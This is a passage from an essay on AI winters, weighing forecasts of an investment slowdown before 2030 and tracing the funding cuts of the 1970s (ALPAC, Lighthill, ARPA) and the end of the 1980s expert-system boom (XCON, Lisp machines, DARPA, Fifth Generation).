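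People have set this limit too low before. In March 2023, another commenter on Grunewald's post, aogara, argued that training costs could not keep rising tenfold every two years, because a run would cost $100 billion by 2032, three times Google's research budget. The following February, aogara linked to a report that Sam Altman was seeking trillions of dollars for chips, and added, "Or can it?" By 2025, four companies were spending roughly $380 billion a year on capital expenditure.

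Kokotajlo also leaves little room for an outcome between a transformed economy and a winter. AI could become a very large business without automating most work. Epoch AI says that AI companies' revenue has been tripling every year, and would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if this continued. If OpenAI's revenue tripled every year from Storm's figure of $13 billion for 2025, it would reach about $350 billion in 2028 and over $1 trillion in 2029. Revenue that high is hard to believe, but so is a $500 billion training run, and it's unfair to extrapolate costs while assuming revenue will stop growing.

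Even if Kokotajlo is right, his forecast only partly supports a winter before 2030, because the impossible run isn't due until 2030. Other writers put the limit at about the same time. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't keep growing at its present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts models with 100 to 400 times the compute of the best current ones in 2029–2031, after which funding for training will mostly level off.

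Funding that levels off is still at a record high. In the quoted passage, Kokotajlo says he expects progress at least to taper off, and he has good reason to expect such a slowdown. Grunewald cites an estimate that the compute chips provide per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years. While budgets also grow by a factor of 3.2 each year, the compute in the largest training run can increase a hundredfold in about three years. With level budgets, the same increase would take 14 years. Better training methods would shorten both periods. So companies could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI every year through the 2030s and still see much slower progress.

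Someone who expects a winter before 2030 can reply that investors look ahead. If they realise in 2028 that nobody will fund the runs planned for 2030, they will sell their shares then. This is plausible, but it adds a prediction about investors that isn't part of Kokotajlo's arithmetic.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, expects the slowdown to come earlier. In a 2026 discussion of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Part of his case concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. In results that OpenAI published for its model o1, a hundredfold increase in this kind of training raised the score on a test only from about 33% to 66%. If Ord is right about the date, investors will have up to three years to lose patience before 2030. That supports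 the forecast of a winter more than Kokotajlo's argument does, though Ord predicts slower progress, not a withdrawal of investment.

### What forecasters say in numbers

Few public forecasts concern an AI winter directly. On 20 September 2024, traders on Manifold apparently thought a claim that a winter had arrived was about twice as likely as a winter. The question "Will an AI winter happen by 2030?" stood at 33% in a list on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The question of whether at least one of a group of AI researchers would claim before 2030 that a winter had arrived stood at 65% in a list on *Which of the following AI pundits will publicly recant the belief*, and the same question for 2028 stood at 42%.

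Traders have been more confident about a bubble. Manifold's *Will there be an AI bubble before 2030?* is about whether economists will generally agree that markets significantly overvalued AI companies at some point this decade. Traders put the probability at 75% on 28 January 2026 and 65% on 19 April. Manifold's *Will an AI bubble pop cause the next depression?* stood at 44% on 9 May. That question stays open until a depression happens and then resolves according to whether overvalued AI shares were a significant cause, so 44% is not the probability of a depression before 2030.

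Manifold also has a question about a winter that people cause on purpose, *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat, will humans deliberately cause*, which stood at 18% on 29 October 2025. Such a winter counts only if polls in three developed countries, including the United States, also show that most people regard AI as a threat to the human race.

These forecasts are weak because the traders use play money, some questions have only a few dozen traders, and all the figures predate the sell-off in the autumn of 2026. Still, 33% is far above Grunewald's 5% and well above the 10% to 21% that the conventional dates give for the next three years.

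Forecasts of AGI are much more common, but a late date for AGI isn't a forecast of a winter. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. In July 2026, the estimate on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

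The institute's definition explains much of the difference. It requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could improve and generate more revenue every year until 2049 without meeting that definition. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Grunewald expected a long wait for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the whole economy, but no winter. His simple model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and he put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%. Narayanan expects AI to change the world over decades and rejects the idea of superintelligence, but he told Bankless that capabilities will keep increasing. An early date for AGI doesn't rule out a winter, since investment could halve in 2028 and recover in time for AGI in 2035.

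A late date for AGI is a reason to expect a winter only if investors are paying for AGI and will not wait for it. Cahn's remark suggests that some are. The panel's median of 2050 is very bad for investors if most of them need AGI by 2030 to get their money back, but it matters little if they need only what Evans describes.

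## How funding for AI fell in the 1970s

In the 1960s, leading AI researchers predicted how soon machines would match human abilities. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research at Carnegie Mellon, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a bolder forecast from 1960, in which Simon expected machines to match the brain's ability to solve problems within a decade. Haigh adds that extravagant forecasts about computer graphics and databases eventually came true. The forecasts about AI did not, and the government agencies that paid for most of the research began to notice.

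### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first field to lose its funding. Over about ten years, the US government had spent nearly $20 million on it, mostly in the hope of reading Russian science without translators. About $11.9 million came from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. In 1964 the three agencies had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. The conclusions of its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), were largely about cost.

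Machines could not yet translate general scientific text without human help. In 1962, after eight years of work, a Georgetown University project tried to produce useful translations, but people had to correct them. The corrected versions cost more than ordinary human translations and took slightly longer. ALPAC also compared the costs of a similar system run by the Air Force with those of the alternatives.

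| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Quality, as ALPAC judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the agency's staff | $40 | Good |
| Machine translation, corrected by people | $36 | Fair |
| Translators on contract | $33 | Fair to good |
| Joint Publications Research Service, which used part-time specialists | $21.60 | Fair |
| Machine translation, uncorrected | $7.63 | Unsatisfactory |

The corrected machine translations cost $36, which was less than staff translators but two-thirds more than the cheapest human service, even though that figure left out overheads and equipment. Most of the money went on people, so a faster computer would hardly have reduced the cost. Correction took 31% of the total, and putting the document back together, with its figures and equations, took another 40%.

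ALPAC also asked 23 translators to translate from scratch and to correct machine translations, and found that the two tasks took about the same time. The four fastest translators were all slower when correcting, and the fastest dropped from 19.5 words a minute to 9.2. Several of the slower translators worked faster when correcting.

Uncorrected output was cheap to produce but slow to read. ALPAC assumed that a reader cost $10 an hour and needed 0.16 hours for 1,000 words of it, twice as long as for a human translation. With *N* readers, the saving compared with the cheapest human service was therefore:

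21.60 − 7.63 − 10*N*(0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80*N* dollars per 1,000 words.

Machine translation saves money for up to 17 readers and loses money from 18 on. One agency made 175 copies of most of its translations, which would mean a loss of about $126 per 1,000 words if every recipient read the whole document. But people don't read everything they receive. If only one recipient in ten had read the whole document, the two methods would have cost about the same, so this part of the case against machine translation was weaker than it looked.

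The stronger objection was that machine translation would bring little benefit. The government spent only about $13 million a year on translation, so even a perfect machine would have saved only a modest sum. Translators were also plentiful. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

ALPAC wanted research on language and computers to continue. Pierce proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which was more than the roughly $2 million a year the agencies had been averaging on machine translation. He wrote the proposal because some people feared that the agencies would otherwise treat the report as a reason to stop paying for this research too. Nelson (1967), covering the report in Science, mentioned both the dismissal of machine translation and the plea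 for linguistics. But American funding for machine translation dried up, and thirty years after the report Hutchins (1996) complained that people often forgot or misunderstood what the committee had said.

### The combinatorial explosion

AI had a more general problem than the cost of editors. Many programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps. With *b* choices at each step, there are *b*^*d* possible sequences of *d* steps. This exponential growth is called the *combinatorial explosion*. The table compares a toy puzzle with three choices at each step to chess, which typically has about 35 legal moves per turn. It assumes a computer that can examine a million positions a second, which would have been extremely fast in 1970.

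| Steps ahead | Puzzle, 3 choices | Chess, 35 choices | Time needed for chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | 6,561 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 12 | 531,441 | 3.4 million trillion | 107,000 years |

The same program that solves the puzzle in about half a second is useless for chess when it searches to the same depth. Even on a computer a thousand times faster, it could not search two moves further ahead. Success on a small problem was therefore poor evidence that a program would work on a large one.

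The usual remedy was a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb for choosing which options to ignore. If a heuristic cuts 35 moves to the best five, looking 12 steps ahead means examining 244 million positions, which takes about four minutes. But somebody has to supply the rule, and a good rule for chess doesn't help with translating Russian. A heuristic may also discard the best move. According to Haigh, the new mathematics of computational complexity made matters look worse in the 1970s. Researchers found that many of AI's central problems were at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

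### What *Perceptrons* proved

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from examples. It was a rival to approaches that relied on search. A perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights. In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such a device cannot do, however long it learns.

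The simplest example is a picture with two dots, each black or white. The perceptron should output yes if exactly one dot is black. Its weights are *u* and *v*, and its threshold is *t*.

- With no black dots, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so *t* must be at least 0.
- With one black dot, the answer should be yes, so *u* and *v* must each be greater than *t*.
- With two black dots, the answer should be no, so *u* + *v* must not be greater than *t*.

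The second condition makes *u* + *v* greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* isn't negative. That contradicts the third condition, so no weights work.

Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. They studied perceptrons that add up the outputs of many small detectors, each covering part of a picture. Such a perceptron can determine whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one detector covers the entire picture. To determine whether a shape is all in one piece, it needs detectors that cover more points as pictures get larger. So perceptrons, too, could succeed on small problems and fail on large ones.

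These proofs do not apply to networks with further layers that can learn. With one extra layer, a network can tell whether exactly one of two dots is black. One unit detects whether at least one dot is black, another detects whether both are, and a final unit subtracts the second answer from the first. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would not help, but they hadn't proved it. Nobody had a good way to train such networks at the time, and today's standard method became widely known only in the mid-1980s.

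Funding for neural networks was scarce in the 1970s, and people often blame Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The book probably contributed, though the approach also lost its best-known advocate when Rosenblatt died in 1971. The research that Minsky preferred, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules, already dominated the leading laboratories, so the decline of perceptrons did not by itself reduce funding for the rest of AI.

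### The Lighthill report

In Britain the damage was broader. The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an American computer, the DEC-10. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Haigh thinks the purpose was to justify taking money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, after two months. The council published it with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

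Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** replacing people in particular tasks, such as recognising printed characters, translating or assembling products.
- **B, building robots:** making machines or programs that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. Lighthill also called this the bridge, because its justification was that it would help the other two.
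- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system:** using computer models to test theories in psychology and neurobiology.

His main criticism was that B had failed. He thought A and C had produced some respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped for, and that A belonged with control engineering and C with psychology and biology. Without a working bridge between A and C, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

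Lighthill, a mathematician, blamed much of AI's disappointing progress on the combinatorial explosion. Programs worked only when programmers built in a great deal of knowledge about one particular problem. The best chess programs played like experienced county-club amateurs, and even they relied on formulas that people had devised for judging positions. Category A, Lighthill's term for advanced automation, also had to compete with ordinary engineering. An automatic landing system based on classical control methods was already better than human pilots, and regulators had demanded a failure rate below one in ten million. Lighthill also cited the conclusions of ALPAC, the American committee on machine translation, so they probably hurt AI a second time through his report.

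The best evidence against Lighthill was a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could hold a conversation about coloured blocks on a table. Lighthill admired it but noted that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about this tiny world. He expected any attempt at a much bigger world to fail because of the combinatorial explosion.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that B should stand for basic research. Its aim was to discover what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they had industrial uses or existed in brains. He argued that B had produced most of the field's new ideas, including programming languages that researchers in A and C relied on. He wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were working on finding good heuristics to deal with it. He also thought it unfair to judge their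 results by the wildest forecasts.

The council also published comments by Michie, by the computer scientist Roger Needham, and by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who proposed the name "cognitive science" for part of the field. John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a separate response, *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He remarked that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the subject and named many authors but no specific papers.

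Sutherland had the better argument about science, since a problem that researchers have not solved in 25 years may still be worth studying. But Lighthill's forecast was better on the main point, because nobody built a general-purpose intelligence in the twentieth century. He was too pessimistic about particular tasks, such as handwriting recognition, which he thought "completely out of reach". Machines were reading handwritten postcodes and cheques by the 1990s.

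The published survey contained no costed recommendations, because Lighthill left the decisions to the council and the council removed his comments on individual British projects. Even so, according to the overview printed with Lighthill and colleagues, the academic establishment, including the council itself, suffered a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade. Some research continued, at Edinburgh and Sussex among other places, but nobody attempted another major programme until a review meeting in September 1982, which led to AI's inclusion in the government's Alvey Programme for computing. Lighthill had predicted that category B would lose prestige and then money, and he helped to bring this about by advising the people who controlled the money.

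### Defense money in the United States

American AI depended on the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). By one account that Haigh repeats, ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. In the 1960s it picked research groups without formal competition and did not require particular results.

ARPA's open-ended research funding ended for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, many people in Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities. In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield won an amendment requiring defense research to have a direct military purpose, and Haigh writes that ARPA was explicitly barred in 1973 from funding anything else. The agency, renamed DARPA to add the word "Defense", began to ask for specific military products. Responsibility for basic research increasingly moved to the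 National Science Foundation.

AI researchers were badly placed to meet the new demands, partly because of their own promises. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was a student at Stanford in the 1970s, later said that researchers felt they couldn't promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. He also recalled talk at DARPA of teaching some of them a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. This is hearsay, but it fits the change in policy.

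The best-known program to lose its funding was DARPA's speech-understanding program, which began in 1971 as a five-year effort to build systems that could understand spoken sentences with a limited vocabulary in nearly real time. Carnegie Mellon and two other teams demonstrated their systems in 1976, when the five years were up. Harpy, one of Carnegie Mellon's two systems, came closest to the original goals, largely because its designers had built in the sentences it could expect. This made it much less useful to a pilot who might say anything. DARPA then declined to pay for a second program. Popular histories often state instead that DARPA cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract with Carnegie Mellon in 1974, but the later date agrees better with the memory of the questioner at the 1984 panel, who placed the speech cuts in the late 1970s.

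### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh accepts that the most famous laboratories may have suffered but denies that the field did. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what most accounts treat as the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. The association grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

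He also notes that the main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, and that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books throughout the 1970s. Growth in the phrase's use had stalled in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age. He suggests that the 1970s got their reputation because people from the elite laboratories gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs.

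These figures don't measure funding. Joining a special interest group cost little, and some members worked in other fields and only thought that AI might be useful to them. A graduate student could join SIGART in 1975 and still be unable to get funding for a robot. The books that mention AI include some that attack it. The association was also mostly American, so its membership shows little about Britain, where the decline was real and long.

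Even so, Haigh is more convincing if a winter has to affect the whole field. Interest in AI clearly grew. Funding fell in Britain and at a few American laboratories, but proponents of a first winter would need to show that total spending on AI fell, and the familiar stories are about particular contracts. By Ohlander's account, even DARPA kept most of its AI programme. The 1970s are better described as a British winter and an American change of policy, after an earlier collapse in machine translation.

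### The power of a few public funders

Haigh argues that government decisions could hurt AI so much because a handful of laboratories did most of the early work, needed large, expensive computers, and had almost nothing to sell. A laboratory that lost its grant could not support itself on sales and had few other agencies to ask for money.

Funders could therefore cut research without being right about it and without following the advice they had asked for. The ALPAC report recommended more money for the science of language but became famous for ending machine translation. Lighthill did not claim to be an expert, but he wrote for what McCarthy called the main funder of scientific research in British universities. In the United States, Congress changed the terms of funding for its own reasons, and good results might not have saved work that had no military use.

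A few public funders could close a research programme in a year or two, but they could cause something like a winter only where almost all researchers depended on them. The American groups that had never received ARPA's generous contracts had much less to lose when the agency became stricter, and there were many more of these groups by the end of the decade.

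## How the AI boom of the 1980s ended

AI laboratories had almost nothing to sell in the 1970s. By 1985, companies were investing around $1 billion a year in AI (Senator 2026, *Implications for AI Research*), mostly because of expert systems. Between 1987 and 1993, AI lost many of its business customers and much of its government funding, even though having both should have made it less vulnerable to cuts.

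### How an expert system works

An expert system has two parts. The first is a store of if-then rules, which people called knowledge engineers write after interviewing specialists. The second is an inference engine, a program that compares the rules with the facts of a case and applies the ones that fit. An invented system for assembling computers might have three rules:

1. If a disk drive has no controller, add a controller to the order.
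2. If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller has no slot and no cabinet has a free slot, add a cabinet to the order.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and one cabinet, and other parts already fill the cabinet. Rule 1 adds a controller. There is no room for it, so rule 3 adds a second cabinet. Rule 2 then applies and puts the controller in the new cabinet. Nobody had to program that sequence of steps. In principle, an engineer can cover another component by writing another rule, without changing the existing ones.

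The inference engine also works with other sets of rules. Researchers at Stanford took the rules out of Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and were left with Emycin, an empty "shell" that could hold knowledge about any subject. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that their leader, Edward Feigenbaum, claimed a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional.

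Researchers knew about the main weakness during the boom. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, noted that systems like Mycin were sharply focused on a single task and that their rules often did not specify the limits of the knowledge they contained. Engineers call such systems *brittle* because they work well on familiar cases but fail badly on unfamiliar ones. For example, if a manufacturer brought out a disk drive with a built-in controller, the three rules above could add an unnecessary second controller.

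### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let its customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical system had about 90 components, and somebody had to check that nothing was missing and decide where everything went. DEC had tried and failed to write conventional programs for this job. In December 1978 it began talking to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who later told the 1984 panel that disappointed customers need not abandon AI. His program, R1, became better known as XCON.

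John McDermott wrote in his 1981 history, *The Formative Years*, that the first version had about 250 rules and took three person-months to write. The rules were longer than the invented ones above. One rule for terminal connections had eight conditions, including the number of free slots and the electrical load, and it only started a check for panel space. After five more months the program had about 750 rules. Special cases had needed twice as many rules as the basic task, and this growth surprised McDermott because the first version could already handle simple orders.

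Six experts then checked XCON's work on 50 orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC began regular use in January 1980. In the factories, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders from May to December. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and confusion by the person reporting. Only the first three were XCON's fault. If each report concerned one problem, XCON got about 24% of orders wrong and 76% right. That is close to the 75% accuracy that Carnegie Mellon had promised, but people at DEC had come to expect at least 90%.

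XCON improved with use. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, with an accuracy of 95% to 98%. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh. One lower estimate is $25 million a year, and some accounts give $40 million as the total for six years.

### Why upkeep became expensive

XCON grew from about 500 rules to about 850 in the second half of 1980. By McDermott's count, only about 100 of the new rules filled gaps in its existing knowledge. The rest added functions that DEC or its customers now wanted, such as configuring incomplete orders in two ways, following special instructions for large purchases, and planning where the cabinets would stand in a room. People asked for more because the program was useful, and each addition needed upkeep.

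| Date | Rules | Possible pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | 31,000 |
| September 1979 | 750 | 281,000 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | 125,000 |
| December 1980 | 850 | 361,000 |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19.2 million |

The last column matters because rules can interfere with each other. With *n* rules there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 25 times as many rules make more than 600 times as many pairs. For example, an engineer might add a fourth rule that puts the controller for a new, faster drive in the slot next to the processor. When two rules fit, XCON's inference engine generally applied the more specific one, so the new rule would override rule 2 for these drives. But if another rule reserves that slot for a memory board, an order with both parts may be configured incorrectly, even though each rule is correct by itself. To prevent this, the engineer has to know about the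 memory rule, which somebody else may have written years earlier.

Most pairs of rules never interact, and grouping the rules reduces the number of pairs that might. If 6,200 rules fall into 100 separate groups of 62, only about 189,000 pairs lie within a group. XCON's rules were grouped by subtask from the start, and in 1981 McDermott reported that adding large new abilities had required almost no changes to the old rules. But piecemeal growth had also made the program repetitive and convoluted, and in 1980 his team spent four person-months rewriting it, which cut the number of rules by a third.

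By 1987 this was a serious problem. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, and that about half of its 6,200 rules changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. DEC was therefore building a successor in RIME, a new rule language it had designed to make maintenance easier. Wright (1993) gives DEC's estimate that 40% to 50% of the product knowledge changed each year. Many of these changes would have been necessary even if rules never interfered with each other, because a computer company keeps changing its products.

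DEC planned for 12 people to run XCON in its first year. By 1989, according to Haigh, the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, not just XCON. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would have cost $5.9 million a year. That is about 15% of the savings if XCON saved $40 million a year, but almost 90% if it saved $40 million over six years, or about $6.7 million a year.

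The larger figure is probably more accurate, since DEC kept expanding its expert systems for years. But a smaller company could not expect the same return, because the cost of automation depended mostly on the variety of the work, while the savings depended on its volume. A company with as many different products as DEC but a tenth of the orders would need about as many rules, and they would go out of date just as fast. It would save only $4 million a year, less than it would spend on the same staff.

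### What other customers found

Haigh thinks the market for expert-system software failed because most companies struggled to develop the skills to use it. They had bought systems to automate expertise, but then had to hire a new kind of expert to maintain them. AI specialists were scarce during the boom, so their wages were high. He contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as ambitious university and industrial research with disputed practical value, and start-ups sold both at about the same time, but the database companies, including Oracle, prospered.

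Senator offers another explanation for the failure of the shells. Collecting the knowledge was the expensive part of building an expert system, and a shell came without any, but customers wanted a finished system for their own business. He also points out that many systems automated only a small part of somebody's job. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so even an excellent diagnostic program would not let the doctor see many more patients. In a large company, a useful system also had to work with the databases that handled orders and payments, but a separate AI program often didn't.

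These problems lowered the return on a purchase, and some of them could be solved. Oracle and other database companies added rules to their own products, where ordinary programmers could maintain them. Customers then got part of what they wanted without buying a product sold as AI.

### The market for Lisp machines

The makers of specialized AI computers failed for a different reason. Most American AI programs were written in Lisp, a language designed for working with lists of symbols. A Lisp program checks what kind of data it is handling as it runs, which was slow on the ordinary computers of around 1980. Lisp machines did these checks in hardware and came with excellent programming tools. MIT researchers founded Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. to sell them, and Texas Instruments and Xerox also entered the business.

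In the mid-1980s a Lisp machine typically cost $50,000 to $100,000. By 1987 a basic general-purpose workstation from Sun Microsystems cost roughly $10,000 to $20,000, and software companies such as Lucid sold good versions of Lisp for it. Some of these workstations were as fast as Lisp machines.

The main cause was the difference in size between the two markets, and Senator likewise stresses that companies such as Sun had far more customers. If a new processor costs $20 million to design, a company that sells 2,000 machines has to recover $10,000 on each, while one that sells 100,000 has to recover only $200. The larger company can afford new designs more often, so a specialized machine that starts out three times as fast may be slower than the larger company's machines a few years later.

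Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987. Symbolics shrank and went bankrupt in 1993, and Texas Instruments and Xerox stopped making Lisp machines. Popular histories probably exaggerate when they describe this as the loss of a half-billion-dollar industry in a single year. Companies had built perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988. At $70,000 each, they would have cost $490 million, so half a billion looks more like the sales of the whole decade.

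The collapse of the Lisp machine market is poor evidence that customers had lost interest in AI, because running Lisp became much cheaper. A researcher with $100,000 could buy five workstations instead of one Lisp machine. But newspapers and investors saw AI companies failing, and most of them probably didn't distinguish this from a loss of interest in AI.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

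DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, when Americans feared that Japan would overtake them in computing. It spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, parallel computers and AI. By 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions, about half of them in industry. DARPA promised Congress military applications, including a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage battles. Haigh writes that the plan assumed existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers got faster.

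Computers did get faster, and some of the research, such as speech recognition, made good progress. But the self-driving vehicle disappointed, and DARPA abandoned it at the end of 1987. That same year Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist, took over the office that ran the initiative. He regarded expert systems as merely clever programming and did not think AI was the next big advance. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that he cut its AI funding "deeply and brutally". The government was also reducing its budget in general. DARPA then turned to high-performance computing, which mainly meant faster numerical calculation.

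The AI research that did get funding may have saved as much money as it cost. DART, a logistics program in use from 1991, helped plan the movement of troops and supplies in the Gulf War. According to a common estimate, by 1995 it had saved as much as DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. The estimate is hard to check because nobody knows what the planning would have cost without DART. The initiative also supported Carnegie Mellon's experiments with self-driving vans, which contributed to the driverless cars of later decades.

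DARPA made its cuts several years before these benefits appeared. An agency that reviews its programs every year or two will often abandon research that takes ten years to produce results, even if the research is good.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry planned a fifth generation of computers for the 1990s. Earlier generations had been defined by their hardware, from vacuum tubes to large-scale chips. The fifth would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The project's goals included machines that could hold a conversation, translate, interpret pictures and reason like people. The ministry reportedly set aside $850 million in 1981, but spending over the project's ten years seems to have been closer to $400 million.

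Other governments responded before Japan had produced anything. Britain started the Alvey Programme, and Europe started ESPRIT, a joint research program for information technology. In the United States, Feigenbaum campaigned for a national program in expert systems, warning that the country could lose computing as it had lost television manufacturing.

By 1992 the Japanese researchers had built working parallel computers with hundreds of processors, along with a programming language and an operating system for them. They had also trained many young computer scientists. But nobody could hold an ordinary conversation with the machines, and there was little commercial demand for them. Like Lisp machines, they had to compete with general-purpose processors that kept getting faster and cheaper. The ministry gave the software away and ended the main project that June.

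The project's failure came too late to explain the American cuts, which had begun five years earlier, although people often cite it as a cause of the winter. The project mattered more at the start of the boom, when governments funded AI because they feared a competitor. They could therefore lose interest when the fear passed, whatever their own researchers had achieved.

### Hendler's explanation

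James Hendler, an AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute who had worked at DARPA, thought three things combined to end the boom. Governments had cut basic research in the 1970s, so few new ideas were ready when expert systems reached their limits. Cheap general-purpose computers destroyed the market for AI hardware. AI researchers also disowned the field's successes, so useful programs no longer counted as AI. Hendler thought the usual story about exaggerated promises was too simple. In *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, Hendler (2008) concluded that another winter would not come if people took action.

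The point about hardware is the easiest to support, because the market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. The argument about basic research is plausible but harder to show. Brittleness was a research problem, and a company selling shells in 1986 was unlikely to solve it. But a better idea was already available. In 1986, researchers popularized the standard method of training neural networks with several layers. The leading AI textbooks ignored such networks, and one from 1983, which Haigh quotes, dismissed them in two sentences. So the field also suffered from neglecting ideas it already had, though the computers and data of the time would have limited what neural networks could do.

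Hendler's point about disowned successes better explains why the winter lasted than why it began. In 1994, *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, reported that the term "artificial intelligence" had once won over venture capitalists but had become "poison". Companies that used AI found it wise to hide it, so a funder looking for successful AI would find mostly failures.

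### What shrank and what grew

*21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) describes soaring attendance at AI conferences by the mid-1980s and a huge boom in North American start-ups, followed by a bust. Haigh found a longer decline in how often books mentioned AI. In the late 1980s, the phrase "expert systems" was as common in books as "artificial intelligence". Both fell steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010 references to AI were less than a third as common as at their peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, between 1995 and 2010.

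Counts of mentions can mislead because they partly measure fashion. Senator found no mention of expert systems in the titles of papers at the main American AI conference from 1989 to 1996, but they remained common at its sister conference, which accepted only applications already in use.

| Year | Papers on applications in use | Titles with the word "expert" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
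| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 32% |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 6% |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 22% |

The numbers are too small to show a trend in the share, and a conference can accept only a limited number of papers. Still, companies were evidently building and using expert systems well after researchers had stopped writing about them.

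AI teaching also expanded. A 1988 report for the Association for Computing Machinery named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas of computer science, and the 1991 model curriculum included that area for every student. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the winter was not worldwide.

Research shifted towards methods that learned from data. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* describes a reorientation around probability and large data sets during the winter itself. Data mining got its own annual conference in 1995. Research on neural networks continued under other names, and a 2012 breakthrough in using them for computer vision helped start the present boom. Work also continued on Cyc, a 1980s project to write down everyday common sense as rules, which moved to a private company in 1994. Its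 founder had estimated that encoding the knowledge in an encyclopedia would take about 2,000 person-years.

### The order of events

The makers of Lisp machines and the researchers who depended on DARPA both got into trouble in 1987, and most customers gave up later.

| Period | Suppliers | Customers | Public funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1988 | The market for Lisp machines collapses | DEC works on a successor to XCON | DARPA cuts AI and abandons its self-driving vehicle |
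| 1989–1991 | Makers of shells turn to cheaper computers | DEC has 59 people maintaining expert systems | DARPA favors numerical computing |
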